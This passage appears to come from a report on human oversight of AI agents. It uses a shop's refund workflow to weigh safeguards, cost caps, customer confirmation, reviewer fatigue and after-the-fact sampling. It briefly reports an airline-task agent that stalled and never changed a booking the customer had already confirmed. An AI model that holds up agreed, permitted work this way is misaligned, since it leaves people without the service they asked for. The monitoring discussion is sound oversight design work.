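Fareed adds automatic safeguards. One switches guessing off for a step when too many accepted guesses prove wrong. If costs exceed a monthly limit, another sets *α* to 0 for every step until the next billing cycle. The first safeguard works well when each guess is confirmed within seconds, but the shop gets its first verdict after four hours, so it also needs a cap that works before then.

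Asking the customer is often better than asking a reviewer. "Shall I cancel order 5817 (two desk lamps)?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the customer knows which order they meant. In the shop's rule, *D* is then close to zero, so waiting does almost no harm. Asking the customer doesn't work for fraud, or when the customer wants a refund the shop doesn't owe.

But too many questions can stop the work. In one airline task, a customer had confirmed a new flight, but the ordinary agent kept discussing where to send the refund and never changed the booking. Chen and colleagues had to add a program that prompts an agent to act once the customer has agreed. Partnership on AI similarly warns that badly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive its alerts.

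More approval requests also make each answer less reliable if the reviewer gets tired. Of the shop's 120 refunds, 2.4 are wrong on average. A reviewer who checks all 120 and catches half the errors finds 1.2 of them. If the shop instead sends only the 20 riskiest refunds, and these contain 60% of the errors, a fresher reviewer who catches 80% of those finds 1.15, almost as many with a sixth of the requests. These figures are again illustrative, and the result depends on whether the shop can tell which refunds are risky. Better labels may not be enough to reduce the number of requests, since the policy in *Can You Undo It?* led to about as many as a simple read-or-write rule.

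The reviewer's own verdicts are a better guide. If a person checks 500 small refunds and rejects none, probably fewer than 0.6% of small refunds contain an error that this person would catch. In the four-hour example, waiting is worthwhile only if that share is above 1.4%. The shop can then stop holding small refunds and check a random sample afterwards, which would reveal a later rise in errors.
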